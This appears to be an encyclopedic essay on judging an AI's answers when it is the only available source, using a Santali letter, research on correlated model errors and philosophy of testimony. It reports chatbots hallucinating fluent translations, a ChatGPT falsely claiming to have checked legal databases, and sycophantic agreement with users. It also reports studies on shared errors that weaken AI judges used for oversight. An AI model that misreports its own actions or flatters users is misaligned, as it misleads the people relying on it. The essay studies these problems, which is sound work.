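# Detecting errors when one AI is the only available source

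## What it means to have only one source

Detecting errors with a single source means finding out whether an answer is wrong when nothing else is available to confirm or refute it. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor, and philosophers of expertise and testimony still argue over versions of that question. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made the problem common because they produce fluent answers on nearly any subject, including those on which the user has nobody else to ask.

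A reader may have a letter in Santali and know no one who speaks it. Santali is a language of eastern India with its own script, Ol Chiki, and it had 7.6 million speakers at the 2011 census. Google added it to Google Translate in 2024, with the language model PaLM 2 as a key part of the effort. But there is little Santali text to train on. In *AdiBhashaa*, Singh and Kumar (2025) worked with native speakers to collect 20,000 Hindi–Santali sentence pairs. General-purpose language models that saw only a few examples mostly did worse than translation systems trained on the new sentences, especially for Santali in Ol Chiki.

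Suppose an AI translates a letter into good English, and in the translation an uncle offers to sell a field and promises to visit in May. A reader who doesn't know the original language can judge the English, but not whether the letter mentions a field. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on translation from Sinhala, describes how a model with a strong command of English can produce plausible sentences that have nothing to do with the original. Such fluent, plausible but false output is called hallucination.

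The AI is this reader's sole source, meaning the only source on the question that the reader can reach. Anything that repeats the AI counts as the same source, so a cousin who pastes the letter into the same app and gets the same answer has not added one. An error is a false answer, whether or not anybody ever finds out. In a translation, that means an answer that gets the sense of the original wrong. Someone who distrusts every sentence the AI produces has not detected any errors, because they doubt the right sentences as much as the wrong ones. A check detects errors only to the extent that its results differ between wrong answers and right answers.

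Spotting a particular wrong answer, estimating how often the source errs, and correcting an answer are different tasks, and doing one doesn't necessarily accomplish the others. A reader who knew that the AI mistranslates one Santali sentence in ten still wouldn't know which sentences of a particular letter to doubt. If the English translation describes an uncle as dead in the first paragraph and visiting in the last, the reader has probably spotted an error, but hasn't learned the error rate or what the original means. Correction is usually the hardest task, because a mistranslated sentence could have thousands of possible replacements. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since finding out that the answer is wrong also reveals the right one.

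### What a novice has to go on

Philosophers usually start with Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), in which a novice hears two putative experts contradict each other and has to decide which to trust. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who rate or certify experts, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records. The reader of the Santali letter starts out worse off than Goldman's novice because there is no second expert to compare with the first.

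Goldman also distinguished esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge, from exoteric ones, which the novice can judge immediately or later. The label depends on who is judging and when. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. It was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, but anyone in the street there will be able to settle it on the day. In the letter, the meaning of a Santali verb is esoteric for the reader and will probably stay so. If the uncle makes the promised visit in May, though, the reader gains a little evidence about the translation.

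Of the evidence a novice can use to judge an expert, arguments lose the most value when there is no rival expert. Goldman described two ways a novice might use them. The novice might follow the argument itself, accepting the premises and seeing that they support the conclusion, but that rarely works because so many of the premises are esoteric. Or the novice might watch the dispute from outside. If one expert answers every objection while the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more, without judging any premise. With a lone AI, there is no opponent to raise objections, so a user who knows no Santali has to raise them. The user can ask the AI to justify its choice of a word, but the justification comes from the same source as the word. Goldman already distrusted quick, polished delivery as a sign of knowledge in people, and polish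 is even weaker evidence in language models because they deliver nearly everything with it.

A user with only one AI can still find some outside appraisals of it, because researchers test AI systems against answer keys and the user can look up the scores. Goldman treated credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify candidates who share their methods and basic beliefs. Eder and Brössel, in a later survey also titled *Experts*, object that some credentials, such as doctorates, reward past achievement and skill in argument. An AI's test scores seem closer to this kind of credential, since someone compared its answers with the truth. But the scores are averages over test questions that did not include the uncle's letter.

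Evidence about a source's interests and biases is also less useful when there is only one source. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. A user who asks a drug company's chatbot about the company's drugs can suspect a similar bias but has no unbiased rival to consult. Such evidence doesn't help with the uncle's letter, because nobody gains from mistranslating it and the errors to worry about come from thin training data.

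A user can check an AI's track record without a second expert, as long as the user can judge whether some of its answers are true. Goldman thought a track record might be the novice's best evidence. The remaining kind of evidence is the agreement of other experts, which a user with only one source lacks but can apparently restore in a minute by opening a second chatbot.

### When agreement counts as evidence

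Goldman doubts that the number of people who hold a belief is a good guide to whether it is true. He starts with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same beliefs, but even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Goldman used probability theory to show why.

Let H be the claim that the letter offers a field for sale. Write X(H) for source X giving H as its answer, and Y(H) for source Y doing the same. Bayes' rule tells the reader to multiply the odds on H by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. When two sources agree, the ratio splits into two factors:

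$$\frac{P(X(H)\ \&\ Y(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\ \&\ Y(H)\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ \neg H)}$$

The factor with X alone measures how much X's answer shifts the odds before anyone consults Y, and the other factor measures what Y adds. Y's agreement raises the odds only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y follows X blindly, it agrees every time, so the top and bottom of Y's factor are both 1 and the odds do not change. Y's factor is also 1 if Y agrees with X 40% of the time when H is true and 40% of the time when H is false.

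Suppose the reader starts at even odds on H, and X gives the right verdict on claims like H 80% of the time, whether they are true or false. If X says H is true, the odds are multiplied by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes the probability of H 80%. The table shows what happens when Y then agrees.

| Second source Y | Y agrees if X is right | Y agrees if X is wrong | Y's factor | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
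| Faithful copy of X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Follows X at random, 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Fully independent | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

The partly independent source and the fully independent source can be equally accurate, each right 80% of the time, but they differ in how often they are wrong at the same time as X. For detecting errors, a source is independent of X to the extent that it is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Independent sources that are accurate will still mostly agree, because they track the same fact.

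Goldman described two ways Y might earn this status. Y might reach the answer without relying on X at all, as with two eyewitnesses or two separate experiments. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for flaws that X never considered, and agree only after finding none. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence about whether experts are independent could assume they are and count them. Goldman disagreed, replying that people in one field very commonly take their views from a shared third party.

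A source can seem to bypass the AI when it doesn't. In *Experts*, Grundmann describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but passes on answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are almost always true, but Grundmann denies that he is an expert, and asking him would not help anyone check the mathematician. A colleague or web page that got its answer from the same AI is in Max's position, usually without disclosing it.

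### Whether a second AI is a second source

Two AI systems from different companies differ from Max and his friend in that neither consults the other, but they may well have Goldman's shared third party in the form of training text. For example, *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes how Santali training text is made from English documents. One AI system, Bodhan-MT, translates the longer documents piece by piece, and another, Gemma-4-31B-it, selects among the results and makes limited corrections. If Bodhan-MT mistranslates a word and Gemma doesn't correct it, any two models that train on the text can learn the same mistake.

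*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. The study used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have more options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also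 agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a stricter measure called CAPA. It takes how often two models agree, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies, and divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would, and different wrong answers count as disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

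They also had AI models grade other models' answers without an answer key, much as a user might ask a second chatbot whether the first was right. The nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

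Those models date from 2025 or before, and newer ones do not look more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known labels. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. For *n* judges whose errors correlate at ρ on average, the effective number of independent judges is

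$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which for these three comes to 1.4. (Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure summarises lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a vote.) Different companies gave no protection: errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 among Google's own.

The same figures can be put into Goldman's formula. If two possible answers start out equally likely, relying on one judge that is right 92% of the time leaves an 8% chance of error. Agreement from a second, equally accurate judge lowers that to about 5% if the two judges' errors are correlated at 0.56, and to below 1% if they are fully independent. The second AI's agreement is therefore some evidence, but far weaker evidence than a user who thinks of it as independent would suppose.

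Preference pairs are very different from esoteric questions, where the user most needs help, but studies of less familiar subjects have found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasts, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters.

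Some of this overlap could be an artefact of the tests, because a faulty answer key marks models wrong on the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks for this in a test where fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65 on the robust measures, and removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys changed their shared error on each question by only about 5%. Multiple-choice formats can also contribute. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that after accounting for overall skill, the largest pattern in 24 models' errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, though that pattern depended on one small model.

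A more serious worry is that some wrong options are so tempting that even unrelated models would choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models in their set of 38 to estimate how tempting each option was, and pairs of models still shared more errors than expected. The correction matters little to a user, though, because a second opinion fails if every available model chooses the same wrong option, whether the cause is the question or the models.

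### Where a second model still helps

A second model helps most on problems with many possible wrong answers. A model asked again tends to repeat its mistake, but another model, if it errs, will often give a different wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers each solve a problem once, and used their most common answer to choose among twelve candidate solutions from one of them. On the thirty problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, this method picked a right answer 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those candidates. A majority vote among one model's repeated answers scored 36.7%.

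Liu also estimated how often a panel will agree unanimously on one wrong answer, an error that checking for agreement cannot detect. In the simplest version of the model, this is the chance that all *M* models err together, multiplied by *s* to the power *M*, where *s* is the chance that an erring model gives the common wrong answer. With four models, the multiplier is under 0.01 when *s* is 0.3 and 0.66 when *s* is 0.9. In the tests, unanimous error never occurred on the competition problems, but it occurred on 3% of graduate-level science questions and on 14% of questions from a broad ten-option test, where few wrong answers are possible.

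Like the competition problems, a translated letter can be wrong in countless ways. Two systems that each made up a letter would be very unlikely to both invent an uncle with a field to sell, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that they didn't make up the whole letter. It is much weaker evidence against a single wrong word that both learned from the same machine-made text. This is an inference from how the errors arise, since none of the measurements above concerns translation from Santali.

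The choice of the second model also matters, because a small model can share few errors with a leading one. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small openly available one. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong far more often, and the mixed panel's majority vote (91.5%) did slightly worse than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose texts differ more in sequential structure share fewer errors. This tendency is consistent but weak, and an ordinary user has no practical way to use it.

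The user also can't find out how independent two models are by comparing their answers. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains that comparisons show how the models' biases differ but don't reveal any bias they share. Hossain and colleagues estimate shared errors from a small set of examples with trusted labels, but somebody who had a trusted set of Santali translations would be unlikely to rely on only one AI.

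Disagreement is easier to interpret. If a second AI translates the letter as a wedding invitation, at least one of the two translations is wrong, however much training text the systems share. The disagreement reveals an error but doesn't correct it, and adding more models may not help correct it either. At least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but identifying that model required an answer key.

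## Default trust and what is known about the advisor

The reader of the Santali letter has to decide whether to believe the translation before checking anything. People face the same decision whenever a stranger tells them something, and philosophers disagree about how much evidence they need. Default trust is a right to believe what one is told without first having evidence that the speaker is reliable, as long as there is no reason for doubt. Anti-reductionists accept default trust, while reductionists reject it and hold that believing someone's word requires the same support from perception, memory and inference as any other belief.

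### Trust without evidence

The best-known anti-reductionist rule is Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle. It gives people a right to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. As Goldman explains, Burge does not base this right on experience, so a hearer needn't have found that people usually tell the truth. Richard Foley holds that it is reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we know nothing about their reliability. Goldman thinks philosophers such as Burge, Foley and C. A. J. Coady are driven to these views because there seems to be no alternative. Nobody has personally checked enough of what others say to infer that testimony is reliable, so without a basic right to trust, most of what people believe would be unjustified.

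Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, replies that such a right is a charter for the gullible. She agrees that nobody could show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on testimony. But she argues that a hearer only has to show that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, and often can. A speaker is trustworthy in her sense if they are both sincere and competent. They are competent if, were they to make that statement sincerely in those circumstances, it would be true. The evidence for this has to be about the speaker. A reader who already knows that the uncle is selling a field can tell that the translation is right about the sale, but the translation gives the reader no further support for believing it.

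Fricker asks hearers to stay alert for signs of insincerity or incompetence rather than investigate everyone they talk to. If they notice no such signs, they should assume the speaker is sincere. They may also assume competence on everyday matters, such as the speaker's name or breakfast, because people are nearly always right about these. On other subjects, which clearly include the meaning of a Santali verb, hearers need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

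*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) uses psychological research on lie detection to argue that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Whether or not monitoring works with people, a chatbot's text gives readers very little to monitor. *Deception detection research* quotes the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who lists nervousness, lack of eye contact and confused behaviour as signs of an unreliable speaker. A translation on a screen shows none of these. Fricker concedes that honest mistakes are harder to notice than lies, and a mistranslation caused by too little training data is much more like an honest mistake than a lie.

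John Hardwig takes a third position, that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, reads him as saying that people who trust the right experts gain knowledge but are lucky to have trusted well. Goldman objects that Hardwig's view leaves laypeople with no rational justification for their trust, and his list of evidence that novices can use was an attempt to supply one.

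### When nobody can contradict the source

All of these views allow that reasons to doubt a speaker can remove the default right to believe what the speaker says. Goldman gives the example of a driver who sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears someone describe the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some right to believe the descriptions, but loses it after looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road.

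In ordinary life, having no reason to doubt a statement is some evidence that it is true, because false statements tend to be contradicted. Suppose 80% of a speaker's statements are true, and that within a week somebody contradicts 70% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. If nobody has contradicted a particular statement after a week, the probability that it is true rises from 80% to about 92%. If nobody is in a position to contradict the speaker, a week without contradiction is equally likely whether the statement is true or false, so the probability stays at 80%.

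Under the Acceptance Principle, a user with only one AI to consult may go on believing its answers indefinitely, because a main source of reasons for doubt is gone. The user still has a right to believe the answers, but that right no longer indicates that they have survived any scrutiny. On Fricker's view, the user has no such right on esoteric questions without knowing something about the AI's competence. On Hardwig's view, the user may gain knowledge if the AI is reliable, but can't tell from their own perspective whether this has happened. A user could follow any of the three policies and still be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

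Some reasons for doubt don't require a second source. Seeing the blindfold was enough to give the driver one. Similarly, learning that an AI saw very little Santali in training gives a reader reason to doubt it as a translator, even though this fact reveals nothing about the letter itself.

### Whether an AI gives testimony

Philosophers developed these arguments for human speakers, and it isn't obvious that they apply to a chatbot. Burge's argument depends on the kind of source involved. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), he holds that a hearer has a default right to rely both on her own understanding of the message and on the rationality of its source. In 1998 Burge extended a similar right to computer-aided proof, using the example of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Its provers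 had a computer check 1,834 cases too laborious to check by hand, and Burge thought they could rely on the output much as they relied on their own memories. But they understood the procedure the computer followed, whereas nobody can give a comparable account of how a language model translates a Santali word into English.

Foley's argument is also harder to apply to a language model. Goldman notes that Foley bases trust in others partly on their similarity to oneself, and a user has much less evidence of being similar to a language model than to another person.

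Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that beliefs from chatbots fit neither existing category, instrument-based or testimony-based. Theories of instruments explain how someone can learn from a fuel gauge, but they focus on the reliability of the gauge and of the person's eyesight, and barely address sentences. Theories of testimony do address sentences, but they usually assume that the speaker has intentions, is responsible for what is said and is the kind of thing that can be trusted. Freiman therefore proposes a category of technology-based beliefs, which come in natural language from a non-human source.

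Christopher Green had already argued that no new category is needed. He counts a machine's words as testimony if a person forms the same belief from them as from a human's words, using the same abilities and having the same experience. Freiman answers that this would attribute intentions and responsibility to machines. He also rejects the idea that a chatbot passes on the collective testimony of the people who wrote its training text, because those people never intended to testify to what it produces.

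Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that Freiman's category comes without any account of when such beliefs are justified. Iizuka keeps the conditions that philosophers already apply to testimony and instruments, and chooses between them by looking at how the user treats the output. A user who takes the output at face value is treating the AI as a testifier. In that case, what matters is how reliable the AI is and how well the user filters its answers. Let *a* be the chance that an answer is true, and *b* the chance that the user correctly judges whether it is true. The chance that an answer the user accepts is true is then

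$$\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}$$

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, the result is about 93%, so a good filter can make a mediocre source useful. For the reader of the letter, however, *b* is close to 0.5 on most sentences, and at 0.5 the formula gives 60%, the same as the AI's own accuracy.

A user can also treat the output as an instrument reading and infer something other than what it states. Iizuka sets a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, and can still tell the time from it because the offset never changes. Iizuka also noticed that ChatGPT often mistranslated certain philosophical terms into Japanese, and learned to replace the mistranslations. This method requires the source's errors to be stable and the user to know what they are.

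Knowing both Japanese and philosophy allowed Iizuka to find the pattern. The reader of the letter would have to learn about the AI's habits from someone else. That is at least easier than learning about a human translator's habits, since millions of people use the same AI and can share what they notice.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that new or wider categories do little to answer the practical question of when to rely on an AI. Bell proposes that philosophers treat the AI as if it were a human testifier, and apply a conclusion about humans to it only if the AI shares the features that support the conclusion and has no other feature that interferes. Fricker's default assumption of competence on everyday matters doesn't carry over, because it rests on what people are normally right about, such as what they ate for breakfast, and a chatbot has no such experiences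 to remember. Her demand for evidence of competence on other subjects carries over easily. Bell expects the value of agreement among sources to carry over too, but agreement among AI systems is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent human experts, because AI systems' errors are strongly correlated.

### Expert style and expert knowledge

Someone who knows nothing about physics can often still recognise a person who talks like a physicist. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, calls this plausibility of style, and explains that it is normally a rough sign of knowledge because people tend to pick up the language of a field while learning its content. But a language model learns to produce text that looks like what experts write, and can do so whether or not the content is true.

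Magnus finds that most of the other familiar signs of a trustworthy source don't work for chatbots either. A chatbot has no authority, because it has a model of what people write but no separate model of the world. Readers can reject an answer because it is absurd, but a sensible answer isn't reliable just because it is plausible. For example, ChatGPT told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone can see is wrong from the name alone. Magnus also thinks that neither asking several sources nor asking questions with known answers works well with chatbots.

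Magnus was writing about the chatbots of 2023, and some of the premises are now out of date. In one example, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. Chatbots can now search the web and open the documents they cite, but a user who can't read those documents still depends on the chatbot's account of them.

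The premise that a chatbot lacks a model of the world was already in dispute. Magnus discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a general chatbot would have such a model only inside its model of everything people write, where unrelated text can cause errors. That may be true, but a user needs to know how often those errors occur, which theory alone can't settle. A source can also be accurate without any concern for the truth, as a thermometer is. The best model in the Colombian law study answered the great majority of questions correctly, which would be hard to explain if its answers didn't depend on the facts.

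The premise about style has held up much better. The invented translations in *Fact over Fiction* (2026) show the separation of style from knowledge that worried Magnus. Making a model more accurate doesn't fix this. Suppose a model writes 99% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones in the style of an expert. That style then doesn't change the probability that an answer is right, whether the model is right 60% or 95% of the time. A user of the more accurate model gets more right answers, but still can't use the style to tell which ones are right.

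Checking whether an answer is plausible may become less useful as models improve. If newer models make fewer absurd mistakes, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones a novice can't see.

### Applying evidence about the advisor

If the answer reveals so little, the user can look for evidence about the AI that produced it. Levy doubts that novices can use such evidence well. He accepts that Goldman's criteria are signs of reliability, but argues that applying them when it matters takes expertise. To know whether agreement among scientists is independent, for instance, a novice would need to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other's work. Track records are just as hard for a novice to judge. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

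Levy compares the novice who judges between experts to a scientist who makes claims outside their own field. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing and regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy sees no reason to expect better from people with no expertise at all. In his view, people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university comes to trust its professors, but someone who trusts the wrong institutions will apply the same criteria just as carefully and be misled.

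Levy has long-running public disputes in mind, such as those over climate change, in which one side may work hard to imitate the marks of expertise. Looking up how well an AI translates Santali is an easier task. The reader still has to take the researchers' results on trust. But the researchers compared the AI's output with translations by native speakers, so their verdict gives the reader independent information that the AI's answer lacks.

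Levy's objection applies again when the reader has to decide whether a test resembles the question at hand. Good scores in Hindi are weak evidence of accuracy in Santali, and any reader can see that the languages differ. Singh and Kumar's results for Santali in the Ol Chiki script are much more relevant, but judging whether their test sentences resemble those in a family letter takes some knowledge of Santali. Magnus adds that a score applies to only one version of one system, which its developer may change at any time, and that accuracy also varies with the topic and wording of the request.

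An AI's known habits can be more informative than its overall score because they sometimes point to particular sentences. Iizuka reports that language models sometimes reversed the meaning of sentences with complex negations or comparisons, left out whole sentences, or repeated the same one. A reader who knows this has reason to doubt "he will not sell unless the price rises" more than "he will visit in May". However, these habits date from 2023 and may have faded in newer models, and a reader who sees only the AI's answer may not notice that a sentence is missing.

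### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, particularly by agreeing with opinions they have expressed. Bell mentions it as one of the traits that affect whether users are justified in relying on AI output. It matters especially when the AI is a user's only source, because the user may take its agreement as confirmation of a guess.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time when the user expresses no opinion, but switches to the user's side half the time when its answer would contradict an opinion the user has expressed. It then agrees with 90% of the user's correct guesses and 60% of the incorrect ones. If a guess has an even chance of being right, the AI's agreement raises that chance to only 60%, because some of the agreement merely repeats the user's opinion. If the user had not shared the guess, a matching answer would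 have raised the chance to 80%.

In this example, the AI contradicts a right guess 10% of the time and a wrong guess 40% of the time, so a contradiction makes it 80% likely that the guess is wrong, just as it would if the AI were not sycophantic. A user who has already expressed an opinion should therefore give more weight to contradiction than to confirmation. Asking without giving an opinion is better still, although the wording of a question can easily reveal one.

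### What a biased advisor can convey

Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it, but a developer may also have an interest in what users believe. Freiman wants any assessment of a chatbot to include the people and institutions that built it, and Magnus doubts that AI companies would have an interest in making changes that would address concerns about chatbots. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out, for a simple case, how much a listener can still learn from an advisor with an interest in what the listener believes.

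In their model, a sender knows the truth and a receiver has to act on what the sender tells them. Suppose a drug company runs a chatbot that knows the right dose for a patient, a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The patient wants to take exactly θ. The company wants the patient to take slightly more, θ + *b*, where *b* measures its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the dose taken and the dose it prefers. Sending a message doesn't itself change either side's loss, the patient can't verify what the chatbot says, and both sides know *b*.

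The patient can't simply subtract the bias. Iizuka can do this with the fast clock because its offset stays the same once it is known, but the company can change the chatbot's recommendations in response. If *b* is 0.1 and the patient subtracts 0.1 from every recommendation, the company has a reason to have the chatbot add 0.2, so the exact numbers it recommends can't keep a stable meaning.

Rough messages can. Suppose the chatbot reports only which of *N* intervals contains θ, and the patient takes the dose in the middle of that interval. For the report to be honest, the company must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages when θ lies exactly on a boundary. If the boundaries are $x_0=0, x_1, \dots, x_N=1$, this means that $x_i+b$ lies halfway between the two midpoints:

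$$x_i+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_{i-1}+x_i}{2}+\frac{x_i+x_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging shows that each interval must be longer than the one before it by 4*b*. The lengths have to add up to 1, so if the shortest interval has length $\ell$,

$$N\ell+2N(N-1)b=1$$

Since $\ell$ must be positive, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the chatbot can usefully send at most two. The shorter interval has length 0.3, so one message means "below 0.3" and the other means "above 0.3". The patient takes a dose of 0.15 after the first message and 0.65 after the second.

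The company has no reason to cheat. If the right dose is 0.2, the company would like the patient to take 0.3. An honest message leads to a dose of 0.15, and a dishonest one leads to 0.65, which is much further from what the company wants because it can't exaggerate by only a small amount.

The table shows the largest number of distinguishable messages for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the average squared distance between the right dose and the dose taken.

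| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |

If the chatbot gives the same message whatever the right dose is, the patient might as well have no advice. This can happen at any level of bias, because if patients ignore the chatbot, the company has no reason to make it informative.

A patient who understands the company's bias loses detail but isn't systematically deceived. The advice "above 0.3" is true whenever the chatbot gives it. A patient who doesn't know the bias can be systematically deceived, and the bias of a real chatbot is rarely public. The model also assumes that the advisor knows the right answer, so it doesn't apply to the reader of the letter, whose translator makes mistakes out of ignorance.

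### Two biased advisors

A second advisor can change this result. Marco Battaglini showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) that two biased advisors can together reveal the whole truth, however large their biases, if the question has more than one dimension.

Suppose the patient needs to know both the right dose and the right length of treatment. One company's chatbot is biased toward higher doses, but the company has no stake in the length of treatment. Another company's chatbot is biased toward longer treatment, but that company has no stake in the dose. The patient can ask the first chatbot only about the length and the second only about the dose. Neither company gains from a false answer to the question its chatbot receives, so the patient learns both numbers exactly.

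The biases don't have to separate this neatly. In two dimensions, each bias is an arrow pointing from what is best for the patient to what is best for the company, and the company has no reason to mislead about movements at right angles to its arrow. If the two arrows lie along different lines, the patient can ask each company's chatbot a question whose answer moves the final decision only at right angles to that company's arrow. The two answers together determine the decision. If the arrows lie along the same line, both companies are honest about the same dimension, and the other remains unresolved.

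The result has demanding conditions. Both advisors must know the truth on every dimension and answer without coordinating, and the patient must know the direction of each advisor's bias. The basic result also assumes that the truth can lie anywhere on an unbounded plane. If only some combinations are possible, a false report from one advisor can combine with a true report from the other to give an impossible answer, and whether the advisors are honest then depends on how the patient would react to that answer.

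Two chatbots from rival companies don't necessarily meet these conditions. They may favour their owners' different products, which would help, but if both flatter the user, they are biased in the same direction. Since their errors are correlated, they also can't both be the perfectly informed advisors that the model requires. A user with only one AI can't arrange the comparison, because that AI would have a stake in the answer to one of the two questions.

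## Why answers alone do not reveal an error rate

Even an AI whose developer gains nothing from a wrong answer makes mistakes. A user who can't judge any single answer can't learn how often the AI is wrong just by collecting many answers and looking for a pattern.

Suppose the reader has a thousand old letters in Santali and asks the AI whether each one mentions a sale. The AI answers yes for 40% of them. That figure depends on three things the reader doesn't know: the share π of letters that mention a sale, the chance *s* that the AI answers yes when a letter does mention one, and the chance *f* that it answers yes when a letter doesn't.

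$$\text{share of yes answers}=\pi s+(1-\pi)f$$

Very different advisors fit the same 40%.

| Advisor | π | *s* | *f* | Yes answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Answers at random | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| Always wrong | 60% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

More letters would make the 40% more precise, but the reader would still have one equation with three unknowns. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without further assumptions a model's answers reveal nothing about the true share, because answers unrelated to the truth fit any true share equally well. Statistical technique can't overcome this limit. If a method always reports a range, and that range has to contain the true share at least 95% of the time whatever the facts are, the method must report the useless range from 0%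 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

Assuming that the AI is better than chance doesn't help much, since an AI that is barely better than chance can also fit almost any true share. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that a continuum of error rates can fit the answers of one better-than-chance annotator, even when researchers have other information about each item.

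### Adding sources

A second source adds equations, but it also adds unknowns. For each letter, the two sources can answer yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes or no–no. The shares of these four patterns add up to 100%, so they give the reader three independent numbers. There are five unknowns, namely the true share and two error rates for each source. With a third source there are eight patterns, which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

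This count assumes that the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the truth about a letter, a mistake by one source doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. Without that assumption, the count would also have to include unknowns for how often mistakes coincide.

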